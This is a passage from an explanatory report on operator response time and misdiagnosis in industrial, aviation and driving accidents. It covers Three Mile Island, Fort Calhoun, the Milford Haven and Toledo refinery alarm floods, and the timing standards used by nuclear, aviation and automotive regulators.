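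The Ohio University review says that the operators were following standard procedures when they reduced the flow. A 1979 human-factors analysis by the NRC found that the plant's procedures gave no guidance on overriding emergency cooling that had started automatically, or on when to stop the reactor coolant pumps if temperature and pressuriser level were high but pressure was low. The two accounts are compatible, because the operators had a firm rule about the pressuriser but no guidance for when following it meant switching off the emergency cooling. The analysis quotes a report in which Essex, a contractor, wrote that nuclear plant procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age".

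### Why the crew kept the wrong diagnosis

The operators had plenty of signals. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

Several of the signals did point to the open valve, but the crew could explain most of them in some other way:

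| Evidence | What it meant | How the crew understood it |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve light was out | The signal to open the valve had ended | The valve had closed |
| The pressuriser level was high | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor | The system had too much water |
| The pipe below the relief valve was hot | Steam was pouring through it | A valve had been leaking slightly since before the accident |
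| The coolant pumps were shaking | The water contained steam | The pumps were at risk of damage |

The hot pipe was the best clue, because one of the plant's emergency procedures gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve. But the existing leak had kept the pipe close to that temperature for some time, so the crew was used to a high reading. The low pressure was harder to explain away, because a system with too much water should not have been losing pressure. The commission thought the operators should have realized from this that they had a leak.

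Human-factors researchers call this kind of persistence "fixation". A person makes a first assessment that fits the early evidence, then does not revise it when later evidence contradicts it. The first assessment at Three Mile Island was reasonable, because feedwater failures usually end with the relief valve closing. According to the Ohio University review, people begin with a tentative picture and act on it, and if the first few results match, they forget that it was tentative. They then find conflicting results mysterious, when they should treat them as evidence that the picture is wrong.

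The answer was less obvious to the operators than the table above may suggest. The table picks out the four pieces of evidence to compare, but the operators had to find them among the alarms while dealing with the blocked feedwater. They also had good reason to discount some readings, since instruments fail and the relief valve had been leaking. The pilots of flight 447 had a similar problem with a stall warning that kept stopping and starting.

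### What ended the leak

At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line that they could have closed from the control room at any time. One operator said that a shift supervisor who had just come in for the next shift suggested it. The same operator also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. In the first account, the supervisor recognised or at least suspected the leak, while in the second, closing the valve was closer to a guess.

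The newcomer's role is plausible, because studies of fixation in several fields have found that breaking it usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation. A supervisor arriving at six o'clock had not seen the light go out, had not decided to cut the cooling, and had no earlier explanation to defend.

Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the crew still did not recognise how much water had already been lost, and they did not restore full emergency cooling for almost another hour. By then the top of the core had been out of the water for some time, and the fuel was overheating.

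### Why the extra time did not help

The crew had less time to act than the two hours and 22 minutes that the valve stayed open. While the coolant pumps were running, they moved enough water and steam through the core to keep it cool. After the last two pumps stopped, the steam and water separated and the core began to dry out. The crew therefore had roughly an hour and 40 minutes in which closing the block valve or restoring the cooling would probably have prevented serious damage, compared with about a minute and a half for the pilots of flight 447 and ten seconds for the driver in San Antonio.

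Either action would have taken seconds. Almost all of the time needed was for diagnosis, which does not go faster just because more time is available. Over the first hour and a half the crew received much new evidence, but they interpreted each item based on an understanding of the situation that was already wrong. Some of their actions also made the evidence more misleading. Cutting the cooling let more of the water boil, and the steam helped keep the pressuriser level high, which seemed to confirm that they had been right to cut the cooling. The long interval helped mainly because it allowed time for the next shift to arrive.

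### Changes to control rooms, procedures and training

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor malfunction into a serious accident, but it put much of the responsibility for those actions on the people who had trained the operators, written their procedures and designed their control room. Their training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, so they had never practised the combination they faced. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS similarly left out the false sensor reading.

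The industry had also had a warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so it suffered no serious damage. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed on the lesson to other plants before the Three Mile Island accident.

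After 1979, the NRC overhauled its requirements for operator training and staffing, and then for instruments and controls. It strengthened the rules on the reliability of relief valves and placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to police standards. Plants also began programmes to collect and share operating experience, which might have spread the lesson of Davis-Besse if they had existed before the accident.

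The NRC also required every plant to review its control room, including the layout, the alarms and whether operators had the information they needed. It published draft guidelines for these reviews based on evaluations of nine control rooms, then issued a final version as NUREG-0700. The National Academies later observed that the industry and the NRC had naturally concentrated on the interface between operators and the plant, but that mistakes in management and regulation can also degrade safety. Davis-Besse supports that view, since a better control panel at Three Mile Island would not have corrected the failure to share what others had learned.

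### Another stuck valve, at Fort Calhoun in 1992

Thirteen years later, an accident in Nebraska tested several of these changes. Dougherty's *Human errors of commission revisited* describes how an electrical fault shut down the Fort Calhoun reactor at 11:36 p.m. on July 3, 1992. Pressure rose, and the relief valves opened and closed again as they should, but a separate safety valve stayed partly open. The operators did not know this and had no second valve to isolate it.

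The new emergency procedures did not require them to find out. They told the crew to keep certain conditions within limits whatever the cause of the trouble. One was the subcooling margin, which measures how far the water is from boiling:

subcooling margin = boiling point at the measured pressure − water temperature

The crew had to kethe coolant at least 20°F below its boiling point, and could switch off emergency cooling pumps only if this margin and several other conditions were satisfactory. But the pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, which made the boiling point, and therefore the margin, seem higher than it was. About ten minutes after the shutdown, the operators switched off two of the three pumps. They followed the procedure correctly, but because the reading was false, they again reduced cooling that the reactor needed.

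Two safeguards that the NRC had introduced after Three Mile Island detected the problem. A computer display that compared the plant's three pressure gauges showed a mismatch, but so cryptically that the senior operator thought the display was faulty. The shift technical advisor, an engineer whose job is to give the crew an independent view, searched the display and found that the front gauge disagreed with two others on a back panel. The operator at the front panel insisted that his gauge was right. The senior operator knew him and believed him over the advisor, who came from a different team because of the holiday weekend.

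Dougherty judges that the mistake had negligible consequences. Nineteen minutes after the shutdown, a disc on the tank collecting the escaping water burst, and clear signs of a leak began to appear in the reactor building. Even if the crew had switched off all the cooling, the core would have taken several hours to melt, and the procedures gave them further prompts to turn it back on. The procedures therefore made the crew rely much less on a correct diagnosis, though they still needed a correct pressure reading. The advisor had supplied the fresh view that the crew at Three Mile Island lacked for two hours, but he had no authority to act on it himself.

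## Refinery alarm floods: Milford Haven 1994 and Toledo 2022

At Three Mile Island, the operators received more than 100 alarms in a few minutes. Computer control has since made alarms easier to add, because a new one needs only a software change instead of wiring and a light. When one fault upsets several parts of a plant, alarms can arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them, which engineers call an alarm flood. Floods preceded an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, and a fire that killed two brothers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022.

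### How a refinery divides the work

A refinery's control system adjusts valves and pumps to keep temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels near set values. If a reading drifts too far, an alarm sounds, and an operator in the control room has to find the cause and correct it, often by radioing colleagues outside who can turn valves by hand. Some equipment also has an automatic trip, which closes a valve or shuts down a unit when a reading passes a limit.

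Engineers choose between alarms and trips in a hazard study, where a team lists the ways a process could go wrong and the safeguard against each. An alarm protects the plant only if someone responds correctly and in time. Under BP's guidance, an alarm counted as protection against overfilling only if the operator would have enough time to respond, and designers often take that to mean at least ten minutes.

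### Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units, and lightning started a fire in one of them. The staff shut down the units around it but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

The storm had interrupted the flow through the cracker's distillation towers. When the flow resumed, a valve that should have let liquid out of one tower stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open, and the tower kept filling. As the pressure rose, relief valves sent hydrocarbons towards the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off excess gas. Liquid overfilled the drum meant to catch it before the stack and ran into an outlet pipe that corrosion had weakened. The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m., roughly five hours after the storm. Twenty-six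 people had minor injuries.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the control-room displays, which gave no overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

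The flood is only part of the explanation, because it lasted 11 minutes and nobody found the closed valve for hours. The display hid the valve's malfunction, much as the relief-valve light had at Three Mile Island. A screen comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out of it would have shown the mismatch long before the alarms came too fast to read.

### How naphtha reached the furnaces at Toledo

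The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the Toledo fire to a small disturbance the evening before. Naphtha is a light, flammable liquid that comes off the top of a crude-oil tower and collects in a drum, where water settles out beneath it. Earlier that year, the refinery had replaced the gauge that measures this water. Water began spilling into the naphtha when the new gauge read 69%, a level the old gauge would have shown as 100%, and nobody had told the operators. The water upset equipment downstream and raised the pressure there until relief valves opened, one of which shook the pipework violently.

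| Time, September 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:12 a.m. | A shaking drain line breaks off and naphtha escapes without igniting; the crew shuts down the unit that normally processes it |
| 10:00 a.m. to 6:00 p.m. | A high-pressure alarm on the crude tower stays active |
| 3:00 to 4:00 p.m. | Managers and engineers discuss shutting the tower down and decide against it |
| 4:56 to 5:10 p.m. | A night-shift operator cuts light crude from about a third of the tower's feed to nothing |
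| 5:40 p.m. | The naphtha drum is 89% full |
| 5:41 p.m. | An operator opens a valve to send naphtha to a gas-treatment plant |
| 6:09 p.m. | Naphtha overflows from there into the fuel-gas drum |
| 6:10 p.m. | A high-level alarm sounds for the fuel-gas drum |
| 6:16 or 6:17 p.m. | An operator radios colleagues outside to check the drum |
| 6:20 p.m. | Naphtha reaches the first furnace |
| 6:27 p.m. | The refinery coordinator calls for a shutdown of the whole refinery |
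| 6:32 p.m. | Two workers start draining the drum onto the ground |
| 6:46 p.m. | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 p.m. | A control-room operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

The fuel-gas drum mixes gas from several units before the refinery's furnaces and boilers burn it. The drum had no automatic trip to stop liquid flowing in. The furnaces had trips, but they could act only after liquid had entered the fuel pipes. To handle an overflow, the refinery relied on alarms and on people draining the drum by hand. The control system was therefore beyond its design limits, although several gauges also gave misleading readings.

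### Decisions under load

The operator cut the light crude to reduce the amount of naphtha, since only one route out of the naphtha drum remained open. But another pump automatically sped up to keep the total feed constant, so the tower abruptly received heavier oil. Its temperatures rose, more vapour went up the tower, and the naphtha drum filled faster.

Overfilling that drum could have shut down a compressor and, with it, another unit, so the operators sent the liquid to the gas-treatment plant, which was out of service. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the plant's tower. A bypass pipe between the tower and the fuel-gas drum was open. The tower filled in about 14 minutes.

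Neither choice was careless, given what the crew knew. Participants in the afternoon meeting had discussed lowering the furnace temperature and putting the crude tower into a safe circulating mode. One of them summarised the outcome in an email but never sent it, and the Board found no evidence that the night shift heard about these options. The regular control-room operator had worked alone at the console for less than a month, and a colleague with six years' experience had come in to help.

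After the alarm for the fuel-gas drum sounded, the control room had ten minutes before naphtha reached a furnace and 22 before any reached the ground. The operators responded late, by asking colleagues to drain the drum, the routine response to a high level. They did not work out that a valve they controlled, which they could have closed in seconds, was feeding it. Between 6:10 and 6:17 p.m., the console received 55 more alarms. One operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed".

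Draining through the closed pipe to the flare could not keep up:

net inflow = 18,700 − 9,800 = 8,900 barrels a day

That is about 260 gallons a minute. A second drain, to the sewer, could have carried more than the difference if fully open, but one worker recalled opening it only two or three turns.

The crew outside could not see that the drum was overflowing, because its gauges covered only the bottom six feet of a vessel nearly 15 feet tall. They believed it contained a nonflammable solution of water and amine, a chemical used to clean the gas. Opening a small valve on one gauge then made its reading fall to zero, as if the drum were emptying. Brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, an operator and a trainee, stayed to finish the job. They opened two small valves to the ground and later removed a flange from a larger one. A gas detector nearby sounded its horn, but someone had inadvertently disabled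 its alarm in the control room. Both men died of burns.

The Board names the release of naphtha onto the ground as the cause, and lists the missing safeguards, the failure to shut down, the alarm flood and the unlearned lessons as contributing factors. The release was the last step, but the brothers were dealing with an effect of an overflow that only the control room could stop.

The alarm flood's contribution is harder to establish. It coincided with the slow response, and the operator's account supports the link. But the crew also lacked a procedure for liquid in the fuel-gas drum, did not know about the closed outlet, and had never practised such an upset on a simulator. Even with few alarms, they might have tried the drain first.

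### Alarm rates and the guidance

The usual benchmarks come from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial plant operators. Neither document existed at the time of the Milford Haven explosion.

ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood. For the period after a major upset, EEMUA 191 rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with" and more than 100 as "definitely excessive".

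| Period | Alarms | Per minute | Per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 275 | 25 | 250 |
| Toledo, 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 3,712 | 5.2 | 52 |
| Toledo, 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 10.2 | 102 |
| Toledo, night shift's busiest ten minutes before the fire | 281 | 28 | 281 |

Toledo's peak alarm rate was slightly higher than the rate in Milford Haven's last minutes, and Toledo had been in alarm flood almost continuously since about 7 a.m. The benchmarks are for a single operator, but each control room had two people dealing with alarms. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each person would have had about 125 every ten minutes at Milford Haven and 51 every ten minutes during the last 75 minutes at Toledo.

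The threshold of ten is a convention, and the number of alarms an operator can handle depends on what each one requires. Acknowledging an alarm takes a second or two, but tracing its cause across several units may take minutes.

Toledo's routine statistics did little to reveal this danger. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a month is 7.2 hours, so alarms could overwhelm one shift for seven hours every month and the plant would still meet the target. BP used a similar measure, with three grades called target, improving and challenging. If September 20 had replaced one day in the refinery's January 2022 figures, the month would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour and spent about 2.5% of its time in flood. August was worse on both measures, and BP's guidance graded it as "improving".

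### Why more alarms can mean fewer correct responses

Suppose that an operator can deal with ten alarms in ten minutes and picks them without knowing which matter. Then, during a flood:

chance of dealing with a given alarm = alarms the operator can handle / alarms that arrive

The chance is about 10% at 102 alarms per ten minutes and 4% at 250. Each additional alarm lowers the chance for all the others, so even a useful new alarm can do harm if it sounds in the same upset as dozens of others. Hazard study teams easily miss this because they consider one scenario at a time and assume that the operator is free to respond.

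The formula is too pessimistic where operators can tell which alarms are urgent. Toledo's console colour-coded the fuel-gas drum's alarm as high priority, and the crew responded to it within about seven minutes. Priorities help less with diagnosis, which may depend on an alarm with a lower priority.

The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas-treatment plant to the fuel-gas drum. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30 p.m. It indicated where the liquid was coming from, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

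### What alarm rationalisation does

In alarm rationalisation, a team reviews every alarm in a plant and asks what the operator should do when it sounds, how long the operator has, and what happens if nobody responds. Alarms that require no action should be removed. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws the same lesson from Milford Haven. It recommends a documented response for each alarm and few enough alarms for one operator to monitor.

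Engineers can also change when the remaining alarms sound:

- A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the reading is well back in its normal range, so a value hovering near the limit does not set it off repeatedly.
- A delay ignores brief excursions past the limit.
- State-based alarming silences alarms that mean nothing in the current conditions, such as low flow through a pump that the crew has stopped.
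- Shelving lets an operator silence a known alarm for a set time.

Shelving alarms is risky. At Toledo, an operator shelved the two high-level alarms on the gas-treatment tower as it filled. He had reason to, since the crew was filling the tower on purpose, but it was about to overflow.

The Board concludes that with deadbands and delays, the flood would have been more manageable and the operators could have prevented or stopped the overflow. Its figures support the first of these claims. The 765 alarms came from only 203 sources, and the six busiest sources produced 47% of them. If each source had sounded once, the rate would have fallen from 102 to 27 per ten minutes. That is still almost three times the flood threshold, so removing repeats would not have ended the flood. The refinery would also have needed to suppress alarms that followed predictably from the morning's shutdown, or to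 shut down the crude tower before the evening.

### Warnings before the fire

In 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed during a restart, and the explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180. The Board, which also investigated that accident, recommended a display comparing flows into and out of such towers, and a control system to prevent overfilling. Toledo had neither for the vessels that overflowed in 2022. ExxonMobil, by contrast, assessed about 500 of its vessels after the Texas City accident and found that 30% needed further protection.

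Early plans for BP's gas-treatment plant included the missing trip, which would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high. The design team appears to have removed it in 2016, after hazard studies that did not consider an overflow into the fuel-gas drum. According to a note in the project's files, the function was "good design" but a relief valve was sufficient. The relief valve protected the tower from excess pressure but could not stop liquid from leaving through the bypass.

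In November 2019, almost the same overflow happened. After the refinery lost steam, an operator opened the same valve to relieve the same naphtha drum, and naphtha ran through the bypass into the fuel-gas drum. That time, the operators cut the flow before liquid reached the furnaces. The investigators asked "why" five times in a row, a common technique that tends to follow a single chain of causes. It led them to ice-like deposits in another part of the plant, and both their corrective actions dealt with the deposits. They recommended nothing to prevent another overflow, and BP did not effectively pass on the lesson to its operators.

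BP had also documented the danger of draining. One of its safety booklets described a 1984 explosion at a refinery in Singapore, where workers were trying to drain liquid from a fuel-gas system.

Since the fire, the refinery's new owner has written a procedure that specifies when to shut down the crude tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that these rules would have shut the tower down before noon on the day of the fire. The Board also reports that the owner adopted EEMUA 191's guidance and now reviews alarm floods daily as well as monthly. Two physical changes depend less on operators' attention. The fuel-gas drum now drains automatically to the flare system, and the naphtha valve can open only 41% of the way, which limits the flow to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to the 9,800 that the old drain to the flare could carry.

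## How much time each field gives its operators

The Toledo control room had ten minutes between the alarm on the fuel-gas drum and naphtha reaching a furnace. The Ford driver in San Antonio had ten seconds to brake. Neither responded in time, so having more time does not guarantee a better outcome. The time available has to be compared with the time an operator needs, and engineers in the three fields make very different assumptions about how long that is.

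### The cases side by side

The table runs roughly from the least time available to the most. It leaves out the Katy crash, which was not a response failure.

| Case | First sign the operator could perceive | Time available | What the operator did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi SU7, Anhui | Obstacle warning (the roadworks may have been visible earlier) | 0 to 2 s after the warning | Took control in about 1 s, steered and braked less than halfway | Acting, perhaps for lack of time |
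| Uber, Tempe | Pedestrian ahead as the road straightens | 2.6 s | Looked up about 1 s before impact | Noticing |
| Ford, Philadelphia | Stopped car in view | At most 3.2 s | Nothing | Noticing, with little time |
| Ford, San Antonio | Stopped car in view | 10 s | Glanced at the road but did not brake or steer | Noticing |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Speed falls below the selected value | 24 to 33 s | Added thrust after the stall warning, but full thrust came too late | Noticing, then acting |
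| Sriwijaya Air 182 | Thrust levers separate | About 85 s, with only a few seconds left after the first alert | Turned the control wheel the wrong way | Noticing, then diagnosis |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnects | At most about 90 s | Raised the nose and kept it high | Diagnosis |
| Lion Air 610 | First automatic nose-down trim | About 8 minutes | Trimmed against it repeatedly but never cut it off | Diagnosis |
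| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Control column shakes and instruments disagree | Not established | Cut off the electric trim before fully correcting the trim | Acting |
| Toledo refinery | High-level alarm on the fuel-gas drum | 10 minutes before naphtha reached a furnace | Asked colleagues to drain the drum | Diagnosis |
| Three Mile Island | Pressure keeps falling after the relief valve should have closed | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Cut back the emergency cooling | Diagnosis |
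| Milford Haven refinery | More liquid enters a tower than leaves it | Up to 5 hours | Kept the unit running | Diagnosis |
| Fort Calhoun | One pressure gauge disagrees with two others | Several hours | Switched off two of three cooling pumps; no serious harm followed | Diagnosis |
| Waymo, Austin | Question from the car | No deadline, as the car had stopped | Gave the wrong answer | Diagnosis |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Requests from cars at dark signals | No deadline for the cars, but they blocked traffic | Answered late | Reaching the request in the queue |

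These times end at different kinds of moment. For the cars, they end at the last chance to stop by braking, so a driver who swerved could have acted slightly later. For flight 447, the time ends at the point at which investigators judged that recovery had probably become impossible. The plant figures could easily be wrong by tens of minutes.

In three of the four car crashes, the driver did not notice the hazard in time. At the plants, the operators knew something was wrong but misunderstood it. The two 737 crews with thrust faults fall between these groups. They missed the fault for most of the time they had, and only seconds were left when an alert sounded. Extra time seems to help operators notice a problem more reliably than it helps them understand it.

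The table can't prove that extra time protects against failure, because it contains only failures. It omits recoveries such as those by the Davis-Besse operators and the TAM pilots, who faced faults much like those at Three Mile Island and on flight 447. Estimating how much protection extra time gives would require records of successful responses as well.

### Margin and chance of failure

The simplest way to compare the two intervals is to subtract one from the other:

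margin = time available − time needed

A positive margin means the operator responds in time. But people differ, and the same person is faster on some days than on others, so the time needed is a range of values. For a given time available:

chance of failure = probability that time needed exceeds time available

Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li and others (2018) in which older drivers were reading when the car signalled them to take over. The drivers took 4.33 seconds on average to do so, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds.

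Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a symmetrical bell curve fits them badly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has such a tail and never gives a negative time. With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its two parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 1.383

The chance that a driver needs longer than *t* seconds is then:

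1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The last column of the next table shows an invented group with the same mean but twice the spread.

| Time available | Chance of failure, fitted to the experiment | Chance of failure, same mean but twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 95% | 75% |
| 5 s | 29% | 29% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 30 s | Less than 1 in a million | 0.14%, or 1 in about 700 |

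A car that allowed exactly the mean of 4.33 seconds would leave 42% of these drivers too little time. The mean also does not show how much drivers vary. The two groups have identical means, but at ten seconds the more varied group fails more than five times as often. Eriksson and Stanton criticised researchers for designing handovers around mean or median values. Distraction made the drivers in their experiment both slower and more variable, and both changes make failure more likely.

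The figures in the table are illustrations and are not suitable for setting a limit. The drivers had no immediate hazard to avoid, and people usually respond faster in an emergency, so 29% is probably too high for an urgent request that leaves five seconds to respond. The 30-second figure is almost certainly too low. One response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, which also involved no emergency, took 25.7 seconds, but the fitted curve gives a response that slow a chance of about two in a million. The drivers' times, like other takeover times, also leave out the delay in recognising a silent failure.

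The calculation also assumes that everyone eventually responds correctly. If a fraction *q* of operators would not do so however long they had, the formula becomes:

chance of failure = *q* + (1 − *q*) × probability that time needed exceeds time available

More time reduces only the chance that operators respond too late. If one operator in 20 has settled on a wrong diagnosis and will not revise it, the chance of failure stays at 5% or more even with an hour available. At Three Mile Island, the operators' wrong diagnosis mattered more than their speed.

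### What a five-second look away costs

Distraction reduces the time available as well as slowing the response. In the five seconds that BlueCruise lets a driver look away, a Ford at San Antonio's 74.7 mph covers 548 feet. Suppose a driver looks away just as the Honda comes into view, 12 seconds before impact. The last moment to brake is about two seconds before impact, which gives these results:

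| What the driver does | Time used | Time left to begin braking |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the road | 0 s | 10.0 s |
| Looks away until the first alert | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Looks at the instrument display until the chime | 8.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Looks away for 4.8 s, at the road for 0.2 s, then away for 4.8 s | 9.8 s | 0.2 s |

One permitted look therefore takes 42% of the 12 seconds that the Honda was in view, and half of the time in which braking could have stopped the car. Cutting the available time from ten seconds to five raises the chance of failure from about 1% to 29%, according to the fitted curve above. The true increase is probably smaller, since a driver who sees a stopped car will hurry.

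A driver who looks up after five seconds should still respond in time, given the average response times of 1.5 to 2 seconds in the simulator study that the NTSB cites. A two-second response would leave the driver in the third row no spare time, although a visual warning would have appeared three seconds before the chime. The pattern in the last row uses almost all the available time without triggering any alert.

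The San Antonio driver's second alert came eight seconds before impact, which left him about six seconds to begin braking. In Philadelphia, a single five-second glance away from the road could have used up the entire 3.2 seconds. If the car had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, the same glance would have left 1.7 seconds. Ford used the same five-second limit at every speed, so the faster the car went, the further it could travel unwatched.

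### Thirty minutes without an operator in nuclear plants

Nuclear designers ask how long the plant can protect itself while the operators work out what is happening. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects that nobody should have to start, adjust or stop a safety system for about 30 minutes after a fault the plant was designed to withstand. If a fault develops faster than that, the safety system should start automatically. Engineers must also give the system enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to last until someone can act.

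European and international rules are similar. The Western European regulators' association counts 30 minutes from the event that starts the trouble, whereas ONR counts from when the operator is made aware, which could be much later if the failure is silent. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where staff have to walk to the equipment.

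The 30 minutes do not measure how long operators take, and analysts use realistic response times instead when they estimate the probability of an accident. ONR also requires designers to show, through task analysis, simulation or observation, that operators have enough time for any action the safety case relies on. A simpler facility with fewer possible faults may justify a period shorter than 30 minutes.

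The half-hour rule also does not stop operators from intervening early. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling after about four and a half minutes, although the plant did not need them to. To address this danger, ONR separately asks for designs in which operators cannot negate a correct safety action. Under the international rules, designers should consider whether a wrong diagnosis could lead an operator to make matters worse. These two provisions address the Three Mile Island accident more directly than the half-hour rule does.

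A 1984 American standard also set timing requirements for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or automation had to do it, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. A current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time manual actions require.

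The US regulator, the NRC, considered automating more of these actions. In *Item B-17*, its analysts assumed that a trained operator would fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early part of an emergency and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. They put the cost of the changes at $72 million for 143 plants, but warned that their estimate of the value relative to the cost could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had addressed the concern.

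### Time and reliability in nuclear and process plants

Swain and Guttmann's *Human Reliability Handbook*, written for the NRC in 1983, uses what risk analysts call a time-reliability curve, in which the chance of failing to notice and diagnose an abnormal event falls as the time available grows. Unlike a fixed waiting period, the curve doesn't treat the 29th minute very differently from the 31st. It is the same idea as the chance-of-failure formula above, on a scale of minutes.

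Bridges (2010) explains in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a consultant's paper for chemical engineers, that the curve assumes favourable conditions, with no other alarms, good working conditions and procedures, and practice at least once a year. The curve also excludes the time needed to carry out the response. Drawing partly on the handbook's data, Bridges infers that nuclear operators who practise each response every year detect, diagnose and act correctly within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. The crew at Three Mile Island faced other alarms and had not practised the response every year.

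Process plants use a simpler version of the same reasoning. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and assign each a rough probability of failure. An operator's response to an alarm can be one of these safeguards. Engineers usually assume it has a failure probability of 0.1 if the operator can complete the whole response in 10 to 20 minutes.

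The calculation depends on the process safety time, which runs from the start of the event until no action can prevent the harm. By the usual convention, the process safety time must be at least 20 minutes, and some companies require operators to finish responding within half that time. Bridges knows of no statistical basis for using half. Engineers may assume one failure in 100 if the response time is more than 40 minutes and they do a much more detailed analysis.

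The ten minutes at Toledo, counted from the fuel-gas drum's alarm, would have been too short for the one-in-ten figure to apply under this convention. Because of the alarm flood, a longer interval would not have been enough to show that the figure applied.

Bridges argues that plants should test the assumption with their own staff. At one plant in Texas and one in Malaysia, randomly selected operators received a card naming an alarm and carried out the response while someone timed them. They had 10 or 15 minutes to respond, and they succeeded in all 78 drills. The average time for each kind of alarm was between two and seven minutes.

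If the drills were independent and represented real emergencies, 78 successes would make a failure rate above about 4% unlikely. But the card meant that operators did not have to notice the alarm, and staff at the sites suggested adding detection, diagnosis and some stress to future tests. The drills therefore show that operators could carry out the actions quickly enough, which was not what failed at Toledo or Milford Haven.

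According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies leave an operator's response to an alarm out of their risk calculations, while others assume it cuts the risk by a factor of up to 100.

### Seconds for an autopilot malfunction

Aircraft certification works in seconds because an autopilot can move the controls faster than a crew can hold a discussion. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) sets out the kind of test-flight delay behind Boeing's MCAS assumption, and varies it by phase of flight. These are its figures for a sudden failure that drives a control all the way to its limit, with one second as the normal minimum for recognition:

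| Phase of flight | Recognition | Further delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring or approach | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | 1 s | None | 1 s |

After that delay, the pilot must be able to return the aircraft to a normal attitude without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force. This requirement is meant to limit how far a malfunction can disturb the aircraft before the pilot corrects it.

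The shorter delays near the ground are based on the assumption that pilots watch more closely there. That is reasonable for a sudden movement, but crews also have checklists to read and flaps to set during the approach. The three pilots of Turkish Airlines 1951 failed to notice their falling speed while busy with such tasks.

That fault developed gradually, and the FAA treats slow failures differently. It warns that in cruise, a slow sideways deviation may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the pilots get an alert for steep banking. It also advises designers to consider an alert for uneven thrust, since the autopilot may compensate and hide the problem. The Sriwijaya crew received no alert for uneven thrust, and the one for steep banking came only seconds before they lost control. The FAA also says testers should not assume that a pilot will recognise a failure from movement of the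 control wheel alone, and the displaced wheel was one of the few signs the Sriwijaya pilots had.

### Controllability in cars

The car industry's main safety standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, ISO 26262, does not set a number of seconds. Engineers consider a particular malfunction in a particular driving situation and judge how many drivers could avoid harm. A hazard that drivers can generally control is in class C0. The other classes are:

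| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who could normally avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible harm and how often the situation occurs. The result determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

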